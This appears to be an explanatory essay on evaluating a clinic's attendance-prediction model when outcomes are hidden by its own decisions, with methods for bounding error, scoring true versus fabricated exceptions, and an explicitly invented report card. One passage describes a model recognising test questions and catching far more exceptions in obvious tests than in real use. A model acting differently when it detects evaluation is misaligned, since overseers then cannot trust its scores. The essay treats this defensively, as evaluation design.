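If the model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment and the clinic cancels it, nobody finds out whether the patient would have come. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on the problem to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, the results can misrepresent the accuracy of the first examination.

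The simplest solution is to run the model silently at first, recording its overrides without acting on them, so the clinic learns what happened in every case. Later, the clinic can keep a random tenth of the slots open despite the model's advice and use those to check the rest. This is acceptable when the risk is an empty appointment, but not when ignoring a real exception could kill someone.

Without an experiment, evaluators can look for decisions that varied by chance, as Angelova and colleagues did with the near-random assignment of bail judges. They can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients with brain injuries whose potential recovery is unknown because of treatment decisions. It evaluates these cases separately from those with known outcomes so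 that the experts' guesses aren't treated as facts.

If none of this is possible, the evaluator can still report a range. Suppose the clinic knows the outcomes of 20 of its 50 overrides, and 14 were right. The other 30 could all be wrong or all be right, so the true share lies between 28% and 88%. The 70% rate among the known cases may not hold for the missing ones, because the clinic may have kept open the very slots where it doubted the model. *Hidden Tails* (2026) computes such ranges for the risk of very bad outcomes. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost, so an evaluator with a small budget knows which to collect first.

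### Tests that reward suspicion

A test can reward bad judgement if its questions are unlike real cases. Suppose half the questions contain a decisive twist and the other half contain nothing unusual. A model that overrides whenever it notices anything odd gets full marks. In a real clinic, 10 patients in 100 might have something odd in their notes, and only one of those 10 a decisive detail, so about nine in ten of that model's overrides would be wrong.

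If each question comes in a fresh conversation, a model cannot count how many questions contain twists. It can still learn to expect twists if developers train it on similar tests, or it can recognise the style of a test question. To guard against this, evaluators can add striking but irrelevant details to many questions, keep some questions private, and hide a few constructed exceptions among real records. If a model catches far more exceptions in an obvious test than among those records, the test score overstates how well it will do in use.

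Real and fabricated exceptions also need separate scores. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that believes every claim and a model that believes none would both score 50%, though they would do different kinds of harm. Suppose a third model acts on 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/40, or 2.25. If only 9% of claims are true, as among the hotel's guests, about 18% of the claims it accepts will be true. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision threshold. An evaluator needs both scores to calculate this percentage for any other mix of honest and dishonest users.

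### A report card for an imaginary model

The clinic runs its model silently on 20,000 appointments, of which 200 involve a decisive detail, and then gives it constructed cases. The two kinds of error are equally bad. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Check | Correct reasoner | This model |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted attendance, all patients | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Average predicted attendance, patients with a decisive detail | 2% | 30.5% |
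| Share of appointments overridden | At most 14% | 2% |
| Overrides based on a decisive detail that were right | More than half | 137 of 140 |
| Other overrides that were right | More than half | 111 of 260 |
| Changes its prediction when a decisive detail is added | 300 of 300 | 228 of 300 |
| Changes its prediction when an irrelevant detail is added | 0 of 300 | 27 of 300 |
| Slope when the stated base rate varies | 1 | 0.6 |
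| Recognises a decisive detail alone, and in the full notes | Equally often | 96% and 78% |
| Acts on a true report that the hospital's records confirm | Nearly always | 270 of 300 |
| Acts on a false report that the records contradict | Almost never | 120 of 300 |

The average over all patients is off by only half a point, even though the model missed 60 of the 200 decisive details. The gap between 96% and 78% suggests that the model can usually interpret such a detail but misses it among the other notes.

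Overall, the overrides reduce the number of errors from 2,176 to 2,080. But the 260 that rest on weaker details are right only 43% of the time, which is probably too far below half to be due to chance. If the clinic ignored those overrides, errors would fall further, to 2,042. The low slope suggests the same fault, because a model that underweights a 90% base rate will override it on weak details.

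The clinic can start using the model now if it lets the model give away a slot only when the hospital's records confirm a decisive detail. This rule also protects patients from people on the waiting list who phone in false reports to free a slot. Meanwhile, the developer should train the model on long files with one decisive line, and on weak details that should leave the prediction at 90%.
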